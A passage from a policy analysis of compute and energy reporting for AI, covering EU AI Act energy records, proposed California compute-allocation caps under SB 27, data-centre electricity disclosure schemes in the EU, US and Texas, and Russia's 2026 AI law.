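The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in the summer of 2026, did not change either computing duty. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 52 and 53. The Omnibus did postpone another duty, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to document the computational resources they use to develop, train, test and validate those systems. That duty will now start on 2 December 2027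 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### What the energy record leaves out

Unlike the compute record, the energy record serves the Act's stated goal of protecting the environment. *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, by four researchers in law and computer science, finds six gaps in how the Act serves that goal.

Inference is the most important of these. The four researchers read Annex XI as covering only the energy used to develop a model. Each answer from a finished model takes little energy, but a popular model gives so many that running it often uses far more energy over time than training did. If Halden devoted its whole building to answering customers' requests for a year after training, the equipment could use up to 1.3 million megawatt-hours, six times as much as the training run. On this reading, none of that energy would appear in the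 file.

The researchers propose a way to cover inference without changing the law. Companies that build on a model need to know how much computing power it takes to run, because they have to buy or rent the machines. Articles 53(1)(a) and (b) require developers to give these companies technical information for integrating the model, so a regulator could interpret those provisions as including the computing power needed for inference. Anyone with that information could calculate the energy used for each answer. Calculating the total also requires the number of answers, which the researchers want the companies using the model to disclose, perhaps as a monthly aggregate.

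The argument is persuasive for single answers, since a customer can hardly plan its hardware without the information, but it does not work for totals. A developer that publishes its weights cannot know how often others run the model. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* also points out that the Act's energy duty does not apply to companies that only use a model. The researchers doubt that courts and companies would adopt their interpretation, so they also recommend that the Commission add single and total inferences to the Annexes through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Act empowers it to adopt.

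The other five gaps concern what the Act exempts or keeps private:

- Providers of high-risk systems record computing power but not energy.
- Most open-source models are exempt, although publishing a model's weights reveals nothing about the energy used to train it.
- Only authorities see the energy figures, so neither customers nor the public can put pressure on wasteful developers.
- The Act ignores emissions that a model's users cause, for example by using it to find oil and gas.
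- It requires no figures for water, which many data centres use for cooling.

The researchers make twelve proposals. On reporting, they would make energy figures public, at least in aggregate, and end the open-source exemption. Developers would have to measure electricity use at the servers, and could estimate it only where measurements were unavailable. The most far-reaching proposals go beyond reporting, and include tradable energy budgets for AI companies and limits on AI training at times of peak electricity demand.

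### The reply, and what has changed

Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's AI policy work, gave a practical reason for the AI Act's modest energy rules. She said in November 2024 that negotiators had discussed AI's effect on energy use but that "it was hardly possible to measure it", according to Euronews (2024). Others object that the Act is a general law and that energy rules belong in separate legislation, such as a planned package on data centres. They also warn that more duties could slow innovation and burden small developers, according to Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025). The EU already has a separate reporting scheme for data centres, but it does not break down a building's electricity use by AI model.

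The objection that energy use is hard to measure is weak for a large training run in a company's own building. The four researchers assume that big developers already track their electricity use because it is one of their main costs. But smaller developers often rent machines from cloud providers that do not give them energy figures. To fix this, the researchers propose a rule like Germany's, which requires data centre operators to tell customers their own energy use each year.

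The Code of Practice makes an exception for developers that cannot estimate their training energy because a supplier of computing or hardware withholds critical information. They may state what is missing instead. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act throughout its passage, called this a loophole in a letter to Virkkunen. Annex XI lets developers estimate energy use from computing resources, but it contains no exception for those who cannot produce even that estimate.

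Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exception breaks the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (2025)). The Commission had replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it on 8 October, encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)).

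The Commission has adopted something close to one of the twelve proposals. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* warned that a company making a small change to someone else's model might become the provider of a new one, with all the documentation duties that involves, and suggested a minimum amount of computation for this to apply. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. In an example from the paper, fine-tuning Bloomz-7B took 15% as much energy as training it. If the proportion of computing power was similar, the fine-tuning would fall well below the threshold.

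| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minimum computing power before a modifier becomes a provider | Adopted in the guidelines, at one third of the original |
| Report energy for single and total inferences | Partly reflected in the Code, which asks for the operations in a standard task |
| End the open-source exemption | Exemption still in Article 53 |
| Publish energy figures | Figures still confidential |
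| Report energy for high-risk systems | No energy duty, and the compute record postponed |

The Commission may next set a common method for measuring energy. Article 53(5) lets it specify how developers calculate computing power and energy, so that their records are "comparable and verifiable". It does not appear to have used this authority yet, but in April 2026 it opened a consultation for a study of AI's energy use, which ran until 15 May (MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026)). According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the questions covered inference as well as training, and the answers will help develop a measurement framework for the Act and design a possible energy label. A label could give customers some of the technical file's information, which is otherwise withheld from them.

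## The case for reporting what AI companies use their computing power for

The AI Act's records describe one model at a time and leave out what a company does with the rest of its chips. Supporters of allocation reports think this is now the more important question. Two companies with the same number of chips would report identical totals even if one used most of them to answer customers and the other used most of them to build a stronger model.

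### AI that does AI research

When people did all the research at AI companies, a company's pace depended on its researchers as well as its chips. AI agents now write code, run experiments and produce training data, so a company can add research labour by giving its agents more computing power, without hiring anyone or releasing anything. Figures for training compute don't include this work, because running an agent is inference.

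In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives this reason for publishing more about its own work. It proposes that companies measure how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic has released a snapshot of its own figures, which it expects would change if companies agreed to slow down together.

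Some supporters want the figures to enforce a slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI research, short of switching off the chips, depends on audited allocation reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that favours slower development. If a law barred companies from using a new model for research until several months after training, a company could break it on unmonitored chips, so an inspector would need an account of all the company's chips. The inspector would also need to know which model the chips were running, which a simple split between research and customer use does not show.

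How a company divides its computing power between uses matters more than the total, but only if the total is also known. Suppose Halden AI doubles its computing power and cuts the share for research from 60% to 45%. Research now has 50% more computing power, but someone who saw only the percentages could conclude that it had slowed down.

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, suggests that companies start with an easier step and publish the computing power used to train each model. They already know these figures and could release them immediately, and nobody would have to decide what counts as research. However, the figures would not show how much computing power a company's research agents use between one model and the next.

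### What the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require

California's SB 27 is the most detailed attempt so far to require allocation reports by law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. The legislature has not yet considered it.

White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker told a press conference that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, said that companies know of basic safety practices but neglect them because they fear falling behind competitors. Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to act, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

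The bill covers "very large frontier developers." Lifland and colleagues explain that the $1 billion spending test counts both staff pay and computing power, but only for research and development on models above 10^25 operations. Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving companies, but did not name them.

Each company would publish a monthly "frontier visibility report". It would cover how the company divides its computing power, what its frontier models can do, and the results of staff surveys on topics including how much AI speeds up their work. Until independent verification starts in October 2028, the regulator could not conduct its own audits. The state has not settled what the verification will cost.

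The bill attaches two limits to these reports, both starting on 1 April 2027. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) had proposed similar limits.

- A cap on research computing. Companies could use no more than a fixed percentage of their computing power for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A delay on internal use. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the company could train it further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

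The bill leaves both numbers blank for now. The cap's effect would depend heavily on the percentage. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more lasting.

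California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for risk mitigation. Data Governance Signal says the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The monthly reports would give the office recent figures for each review.

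The computing power for a minimum safety share could come from research or from customers. If Halden divides 100 units into 60 for research, 35 for customers and 5 for risk mitigation, it could triple the risk mitigation share by taking ten units from either of the others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. Taking the units from research delays new capabilities, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for each one. But the world also spends longer at each level of risk, and customers wait longer for better models. If customers would gain a great deal from reaching the end of this period of development, it is better to take the units from them. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from research too.

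In Gan's baseline, giving safety work extra computing power early on, taken from customer use, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also takes computing power from research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured well. A regulator cannot tell from the safety share alone whether the extra computing power came from customer use or research, so the report needs all three categories.

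### How one activity changes the shares

An activity often has two purposes. Suppose Halden sells access to a finished model and also uses it, perhaps on the same chips, to write practice problems for training the next one. Whether writing these problems counts as research depends on the rule for sorting activities.

Halden's 100 units for one month might go to the following activities:

- 60 units for experiments, training and research agents;
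- 10 units for writing practice problems with the customer-facing model;
- 20 units for customers' requests that Halden never uses again;
- 5 units for customers' requests that Halden later uses as training data;
- 3 units for safety research that also makes its models more capable;
- 2 units for detecting misuse.

| Rule for sorting the activities | Research and development | Serving customers | Risk mitigation |
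|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the customer-facing model does counts as serving customers | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Writing practice problems counts as research | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Customers' requests later used for training also count as research | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Safety work that improves capabilities also counts as research | 78% | 20% | 2% |

Halden's chips do the same work in every row. With a 65% cap, Halden would comply under the first rule and break the law under the other three.

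Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, favour something like the last row. They count any computing that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, and they list customers' requests that feed into training separately. In their hypothetical example, an unrestrained company uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities and 19% for customers. After a slowdown, these shares are 20% and 51%.

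To produce such a report, a company would log every job with the chips it used, how long it ran and who started it. For a customer's request, the company would also record whether it later trained on that request. It would then sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand, and add up the hours. It would list idle chips separately, because a company with many could make its research share look smaller by including them in the total. Halden has no idle chips in the example.

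### Relabelling and the effect of a cap

If a cap depended on which row of the table companies chose, they would have a reason to choose the first. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can track exactly which work makes AI more capable. They want one that still slows progress when companies rename their projects to get around it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. Treating everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simplest, but a cap would then give companies no reason to move computing power to safety, or to customers, whose access spreads both the benefits of AI and knowledge of what it can do. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions but put doubtful cases in the capabilities category.

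Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they claim are not capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power each used. If a tenth of the computing power claimed for such projects really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

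Developers could also exploit SB 27's loose rules on counting operations by choosing which chips to assign to research. Suppose half of Halden's 100 units come from older chips and half from newer ones that are no better for research, but Halden chooses a method that counts each newer unit double, bringing the total to 150. If it runs its 60 units of research on all 50 older units and 10 newer ones, research counts as 70 of those 150, or 47%, instead of the 60% that an even count would give.

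Companies could also move research outside the categories. The bill's limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies will do their research with smaller ones. They think a new small model can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models. A startup could also do research with Halden's model as a paying customer, and Halden would report that computing as serving customers. If Halden then obtained the results, the cap would have achieved little.

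A percentage cap has another weakness, even if companies report honestly: they can meet it without cutting research. Suppose Halden reports 78% under the strictest rule and faces a cap of 65%. It could cut research by 13 units, or it could keep all 78 and rent another 20 units for customers, because 78 is 65% of 120. Research would then continue at the same pace, unless chips were too scarce or customers too few. According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous commentator Roon likes some of the bill's other provisions but worries about fractional caps as a measure. A limit on the absolute amount of research computing would fix this weakness, but it would require companies to report operations or chip-hours as well as percentages.

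The sponsors' main safeguard against false figures is independent verification, which would start eighteen months after the caps. Until then, companies would have strong reasons to understate how much computing power they use for research and little chance of being caught. Starting the audits earlier, or the caps later, would fix this, but the sponsors are reluctant to wait. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks AI could begin fully improving itself in 2027 and invites critics to suggest improvements to the bill, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Dean and Larsen would meanwhile make companies publish their figures where misreporting carries real liability, such as in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors.

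Monthly publication could also help rivals. If Halden's research share jumped from 60% to 75%, competitors might guess that it had begun a large training run. Anthropic chose to publish a snapshot, which suggests that at least one leading company can tolerate some disclosure, though a single snapshot reveals less than a monthly series. Publishing quarterly averages would hide most training runs, and the regulator could still receive the monthly figures in private.

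### What allocation figures would add to METR's assessment

The best outside evidence on AI-driven research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

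A monthly allocation report would not have shown this by itself, because it measures the computing power used for research, while METR was estimating the resulting progress. If AI makes each unit of research computing more productive, progress can double while the research share stays at 60%.

The figures would be more useful for explaining a speed-up that someone had already detected. Suppose Halden's models start improving twice as fast. If its research computing has also doubled, extra chips may explain much of the change. If its research computing has barely grown, better methods or more capable agents are the more likely cause, and progress could keep accelerating without any new hardware. To tell these cases apart, officials would need to know total research computing, with a separate figure for the computing used by AI agents. The capability results and staff surveys in SB 27's reports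 would also help.

Regular publication would also make outsiders less dependent on what a company lets an evaluator reveal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This supports the worry that disclosure could help rivals, at least for detailed evidence on research methods. Percentages reveal far less about how to build a better model, which also makes them a poor substitute for the evidence METR saw.

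### Proposals in Congress

The main federal bills of 2026 focus on testing models and stopping dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) uses computing power as a threshold. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

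The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to SB 27. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might learn how a company divides its computing power without the public seeing the figures.

Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a separate bipartisan transparency bill in September. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. It is unclear whether this bill or any of the other three would make companies report the computing power they use or plan to use.

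Congress could also stop California from acting. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years after enactment. According to Newsweek, the draft could conflict with some of California's proposals as written. SB 27's cap on research computing would obviously be at risk. The monthly reports might be easier to defend if California separated them from the cap, since a company can publish how it uses its chips without changing how it develops its models.

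## The case for reports that help plan electricity supply

Electricity planners need to know how much power a company's chips will draw, where, and from what date, but not what the chips calculate. Reports for planners therefore give kilowatts rather than numbers of computing operations, and are usually filed by data center operators rather than AI developers.

### Why planners want to know early

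A company can build a data centre in two or three years. A high-voltage line can take a decade because it needs permits and land along its whole route, and a large power station often takes longer to build than the data centre it would supply. Network companies and regulators therefore have to commit money before the demand appears. The company choosing the site and ordering the chips is the first to know about that demand.

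If planners underestimate demand, new sites wait for connections and electricity becomes scarcer for everyone else, while if they overestimate it, households can end up paying for lines that nobody uses. In September 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider charging data centres above 100 megawatts the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would not require a report, but a company that pays for its own upgrades has a reason to request only the power it needs.

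European officials make a similar case. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity, and the European Commission (2025) considers the lack of real consumption data a fundamental obstacle to regulating the sector. NEPIC's *Artificial intelligence*, an overview by a law firm, describes growing pressure for a British reporting scheme that would let energy and water suppliers assess future demand and weigh it against other needs. Environmental groups want the same figures to judge how a site affects the local water supply and emissions.

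The planning argument is strongest for demand forecasts, but most of the duties that legislators have written or proposed cover past consumption, which a network company can already read from its own meters. Past figures still give a ministry a national total that no single network company has. They also show how much of its installed capacity a typical site uses, which helps planners judge the next request more realistically.

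### The European reporting scheme

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres to report their energy use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which is in force, sets out the details and applies to operators of data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The invented company Halden AI's 150-megawatt building is 300 times that size. The threshold depends only on power demand, so the scheme covers a bank's servers as well as an AI cluster.

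Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and, since 2025, have had to file by 15 May every year. They file a separate report for each data centre location, covering the previous calendar year.

The industry association EUDCA counts 18 indicators on energy and sustainability, two on computing capacity and four on data traffic, besides basic facts about the site. Electricity planners would get most use from these:

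- the installed IT power demand, averaged over the year if it changed;
- the energy used by the whole site and, separately, by its IT equipment;
- the energy supplied by back-up generators;
- any help the site gives the grid, such as moving its demand away from peak hours, and the battery capacity it offers for this.

The list does not include a site's highest actual demand during the year, although a network has to be able to carry that peak. If Halden's equipment drew 90 megawatts on average, Halden would report about 790,000 megawatt-hours for it, whether the draw stayed at 90 megawatts all year or swung between 30 and 150. The installed demand gives planners a ceiling, but it does not show when or how often the site comes close to it.

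The scheme does not cover future demand either. If Halden opens its building in January 2027, its first report is due on 15 May 2028, sixteen months after the chips start running and years after the network company had to begin work on the connection.

Operators also report computing capacity so that officials can compare it with energy use, but the measures are of little use for AI. Operators report storage in petabytes and server capacity as the sum of each machine's score on SERT, a standard test of server performance and efficiency. A SERT score cannot be converted into FLOP/s. Operators can look up a server's score by the part number of its central processor, but an AI cluster does most of its calculation on separate accelerator chips. Operators also need only include servers installed since the regulation took effect in 2024. Two data centres with the same total score could therefore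 differ greatly in how fast they can train a model.

### What operators have reported so far

Many operators did not take part in the first round of reporting. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, counts reports from 770 data centres, 35% of an estimated 2,199. Germany, which has its own reporting law, had the highest reporting rate among the larger countries, with 335 of 456 data centres. In France, 133 of 264 reported, and in Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of all electricity, only 18 of 123 did. Six countries supplied no usable figures.

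The 35% is not a compliance rate, because the estimated total includes an unknown number of sites below 500 kilowatts, most of which don't have to report. Also, 162 of the 770 reports came from sites that were below the threshold or did not give their size. Still, small sites alone are unlikely to explain gaps as large as Ireland's. The Green Web Foundation, an environmental group, knew of no consequences for operators who failed to report.

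More recent Dutch figures suggest better coverage. In the first round, 39 data centres above the threshold reported. According to *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the Netherlands Enterprise Agency listed 104 by September 2026. The Dutch industry association counted 186 commercial data centres of that size at the end of 2025, so a planner relying on the agency's list would still have missed a large part of the sector.

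Even an incomplete sample can help to calibrate forecasts. In the first round, the median installed IT power demand was 1,287 kilowatts. The median energy use of IT equipment was about 5.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 614 kilowatts. Very roughly, a typical site drew half of what its equipment was built to draw, which would help a planner assess connection requests.

The averages give a very different ratio, with equipment drawing only about a tenth of its installed demand. Part of the difference could come from large sites that were still filling up, or from operators entering figures in the wrong unit, which the consultants suspect may have distorted some of the data. Planners would need to know which explanation is right before using either ratio.

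The regulation also gives network companies no special access to the reports. The European Commission can see every report, and each national government can see those from its own territory, but both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public gets national and EU totals for installed demand, energy and water, along with average efficiency ratios, which the Commission presents on an online dashboard. An engineer planning a substation outside Dublin cannot tell from the Irish total which side of the city the load is on.

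### The 2026 rating scheme and the dispute over secrecy

On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a second regulation, which would give each data centre a public label. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft, and the final text may differ. Each site would get a grade from A to G for its energy use and another for its water use, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. The energy grade would depend on power usage effectiveness, which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A ratio of 1.15 or less would earn an A.

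The draft also lets operators report on data centres that are still being designed or built. This is the scheme's first step towards covering future demand, but it is voluntary, so a company can keep a site secret by not reporting it. Companies that want to advertise an efficient design do have a reason to take part.

Planners can learn very little about load from an efficiency grade. If Halden's building uses 165 megawatts to run 150 megawatts of equipment, its ratio is 1.1 and it gets an A, but so does a one-megawatt data centre with the same ratio. The grade also doesn't measure how much useful computing the equipment does with its electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised this gap in the spring draft.

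The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports wants the Commission to publish the underlying figures for each site. Its reporters filed freedom of information requests in all 27 member states (*Data Centre Silence*, 2026). In September 2026 they took the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty guaranteeing public access to environmental information. The newsroom's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the labels conceal how much strain each site puts on the grid and the water supply, and that residents need the underlying figures to take part in decisions about new sites.

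A ministry can plan with confidential figures if it can share them with the network companies, so the planning argument alone does not settle whether the figures should be published. Publication matters more for residents who want to challenge a plan and for researchers who want to check the ministry's total.

The Commission also has a use for the data in preparing minimum performance standards for data centres. Its consultation is open until 14 December 2026, and it plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

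### The Barragán and Beyer bill

In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act on 8 June 2026. Senator Ed Markey introduced a companion bill the next day. Both bills are still in committee. The new version would require companies to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whereas reporting would have been voluntary under a 2024 version.

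The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) covers any data centre, or group of connected sites, that runs AI training or inference at scale and has a rated capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. Counting connected sites together prevents a company from avoiding the reporting duty by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. The threshold is a hundred times that of the European scheme, which does not single out AI.

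The EPA would write the reporting rules with help from other agencies and a group of outside experts. Operators would report their electricity use and capacity, and how much of their power came from the grid, from their own generators and from back-up systems. They would also report computing performance per watt, carbon emissions per task, water use, pollution, noise and electronic waste. The reports would need enough detail for the EPA to verify them, and the agency would publish them without confidential business information.

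The EPA would first ask an operator to correct a reporting failure, and could fine the operator only if the report was still missing six months after it was due. The fine would depend on the size of the data centre and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no amount. It also sets no deadline for the EPA to finish the reporting rules, so the first reports could be years away.

Operators would not have to report their expected demand. The EPA would produce the bill's only forecast, as part of a study of AI's environmental and energy effects. The study would look two, five and ten years ahead and would be due within a year of the bill's passage, probably before the first company reports. The agency would therefore have to project demand without the companies' plans, unless they volunteered them.

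Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Barragán sits on one of the committees responsible for the bill. That improves the bill's chances in the House, but the current Congress ends that month, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Other federal proposals also focus on past use. An amendment published by the Office of Senator Durbin and a separate Senate bill, S. 4213, would both require data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts to report the previous year's energy and water use to their state annually. The federal data centre bill that would require an estimate 180 days in advance comes closer to what planners want, but by then the network company must already have built most of the connection.

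### Federal surveys and the Texas disclosure duty

The federal government can collect figures on past energy use without a new law, because the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, can already require companies to answer its surveys. Finding the right companies is harder. When the EIA tried to study data centres alongside its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, its lists of sites were incomplete and respondents were reluctant. In 2026 it turned to pilot surveys in regions with many data centres, including Texas and northern Virginia. The pilots test the questions and the method, and do not create a standing duty to report.

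Texas's Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, deals directly with future demand. The law is in force and applies to customers who request a connection of 75 megawatts or more. It directs the state's Public Utility Commission to write standards that require these customers to disclose whether they are pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere whose approval would lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. Customers must also disclose their on-site back-up generation and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, a fee that discourages speculative requests.

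Suppose Halden wants one new 150-megawatt building and asks three Texan utilities for a connection, planning to accept the first good offer. Without the disclosure, the three requests look like 450 megawatts of new demand. Each utility would know from the disclosure that it may never have to supply the 150 megawatts, but someone would still have to match the three requests to get the correct total. The grid operator is better placed to do that than any single utility.

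The duty could miss duplicates that come from different applicants. If three landowners each request a connection hoping to attract Halden as a tenant, each has made only one request and has nothing to disclose. The law also does not produce a company-wide demand forecast. It removes one known source of error from forecasts but does not ensure that they are accurate.

The laws and bills use megawatts or kilowatts to decide who is covered, and all of them except the EIA pilots set a fixed threshold.

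| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Past or future demand | Who sees figures for a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | In force | Data centres of 500 kW or more | Past | The Commission and the national government |
| EU rating scheme | Published September 2026, first labels expected in 2027 | As above | Past; voluntary reports on planned sites in the July draft | The public sees grades |
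| Barragán and Beyer bill | In committee | AI data centres above 50 MW | Past | The public, except for confidential business information |
| Durbin amendment and S. 4213 | Proposed | Data centres of 25 MW or more | Past | The state |
| EIA surveys | Pilots | Data centres in selected regions | Past | The EIA |
| Texas SB 6 | In force | Customers requesting 75 MW or more | Future | The local utility |

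### What an AI regulator could learn from energy figures

An AI regulator with access to energy reports could find the large sites and rule out the small ones. A data centre that drew 500 kilowatts to run Halden's type of chip at 40% of its maximum speed would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The European database should therefore include almost any single site that could train a model above that threshold within a year on similar chips, if its operator complies. More efficient chips would let smaller sites exceed the threshold.

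The American bill's 50-megawatt threshold is too high for this purpose. A site just below it, with the same chips, could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Its owner could train a model that falls under California's SB 53 without sending the EPA a report.

Energy figures are much less informative about what a large site is doing. The electricity for Halden's 60-day training run could also power two months of answering customers' requests, or of running a cloud provider's websites, email and company databases. Changes in energy use over time can also mislead. If Halden replaced its chips with ones that did twice as many operations for the same electricity, its computing power would double but its meter readings would stay the same.

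The timing of electricity use can help indicate whether a company is training a model or serving customers. A long training run tends to keep demand high for weeks, whereas customers' requests rise and fall with the working day. The EU scheme collects annual totals, which do not show this pattern. Hourly readings would show it, but a company can fill the quiet hours with research agents or other work, so a steady load would not prove that it was training a model.

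The reports may not identify the AI company. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents space to customers who install their own machines. The EU regulation lets the operator collect its customers' figures anonymously and report on the building as a whole. If Halden rented half of the space, the Commission would see the operator's name and the building's total consumption.

The AI Act's energy record has the opposite gap. It describes a model, but the Act does not expressly require the developer to name the building where it trained the model. The Commission can obtain both sets of figures. If developers had to name the site and dates of training, and operators had to keep monthly readings, officials could check whether a building had used enough electricity for the training run a developer described.

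## The case for reports that help governments plan national computing capacity

A government that builds, subsidises or rations computing power must decide how much the country should have and who should get to use it, whereas electricity planners respond to data centres that companies have already decided to build. Supporters of capacity planning see computing power as a national resource whose shortage can hold back universities, hospitals and domestic AI companies. On this view, officials need to know how much computing power organisations use now and how much more they expect to need.

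Russia and Kazakhstan have passed AI laws built around state support of this kind. Neither law requires companies to report both figures.

### Why present use is not enough

The amount of computing power in use can't exceed the capacity available. If a public cluster of 1,000 chips is always full, its operator will report that 1,000 chips are in use, whether meeting everyone's needs would take another ten chips or another ten thousand. Only the people who couldn't get the computing power they needed know how large the shortage is, so a planner has to ask them.

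Demand estimates can also mislead a government that does not know how much of the country's existing computing capacity is in use. Suppose companies want 600 more chips while universities leave 800 suitable ones idle. Sharing the idle chips would meet the whole need, but a government that saw only the companies' requests would buy unnecessary hardware.

The total also doesn't show what kind of computing the country lacks. A thousand sites with 100 chips each together have as many chips as the hypothetical company Halden AI. Halden could not readily train its model on them, because they do not form one cluster, but it could still use them to answer customers' requests. A useful forecast would therefore separate training from inference. It would also give dates, preferably several years ahead.

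### Russia: from subsidised data centres to a minimum cluster size

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft AI law on 18 March 2026. As the law firm KKMP explains in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), the government would have kept a list of favoured data centres and supercomputers. Their owners would have received tax breaks, priority connection to the grid, relief from connection fees and electricity below the usual industrial price. KKMP's summary mentions no duty to report computing power or expected need, though officials would have collected data from the operators of AI systems about incidents and security risks.

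By June the government had cut the bill to 13 articles and dropped the part on AI data centres, as Mironenko (2026) reports in *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили*. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted the shorter bill on 8 July. It became Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July, according to AEB's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), and came into force on 1 September, apart from some provisions that take effect on 1 March 2027.

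The law covers models with at least one billion parameters, and it contains neither a compute threshold nor a requirement to report compute. It offers state support to "sovereign" models, whose development a Russian company must control at every stage, and to "national" models, which may include foreign components under an open licence. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers of both must keep the model secure, set rules for operating it, and document its key parameters and limitations. The documentation must be detailed enough for an information security assessment, which does not obviously require a figure for computing power.

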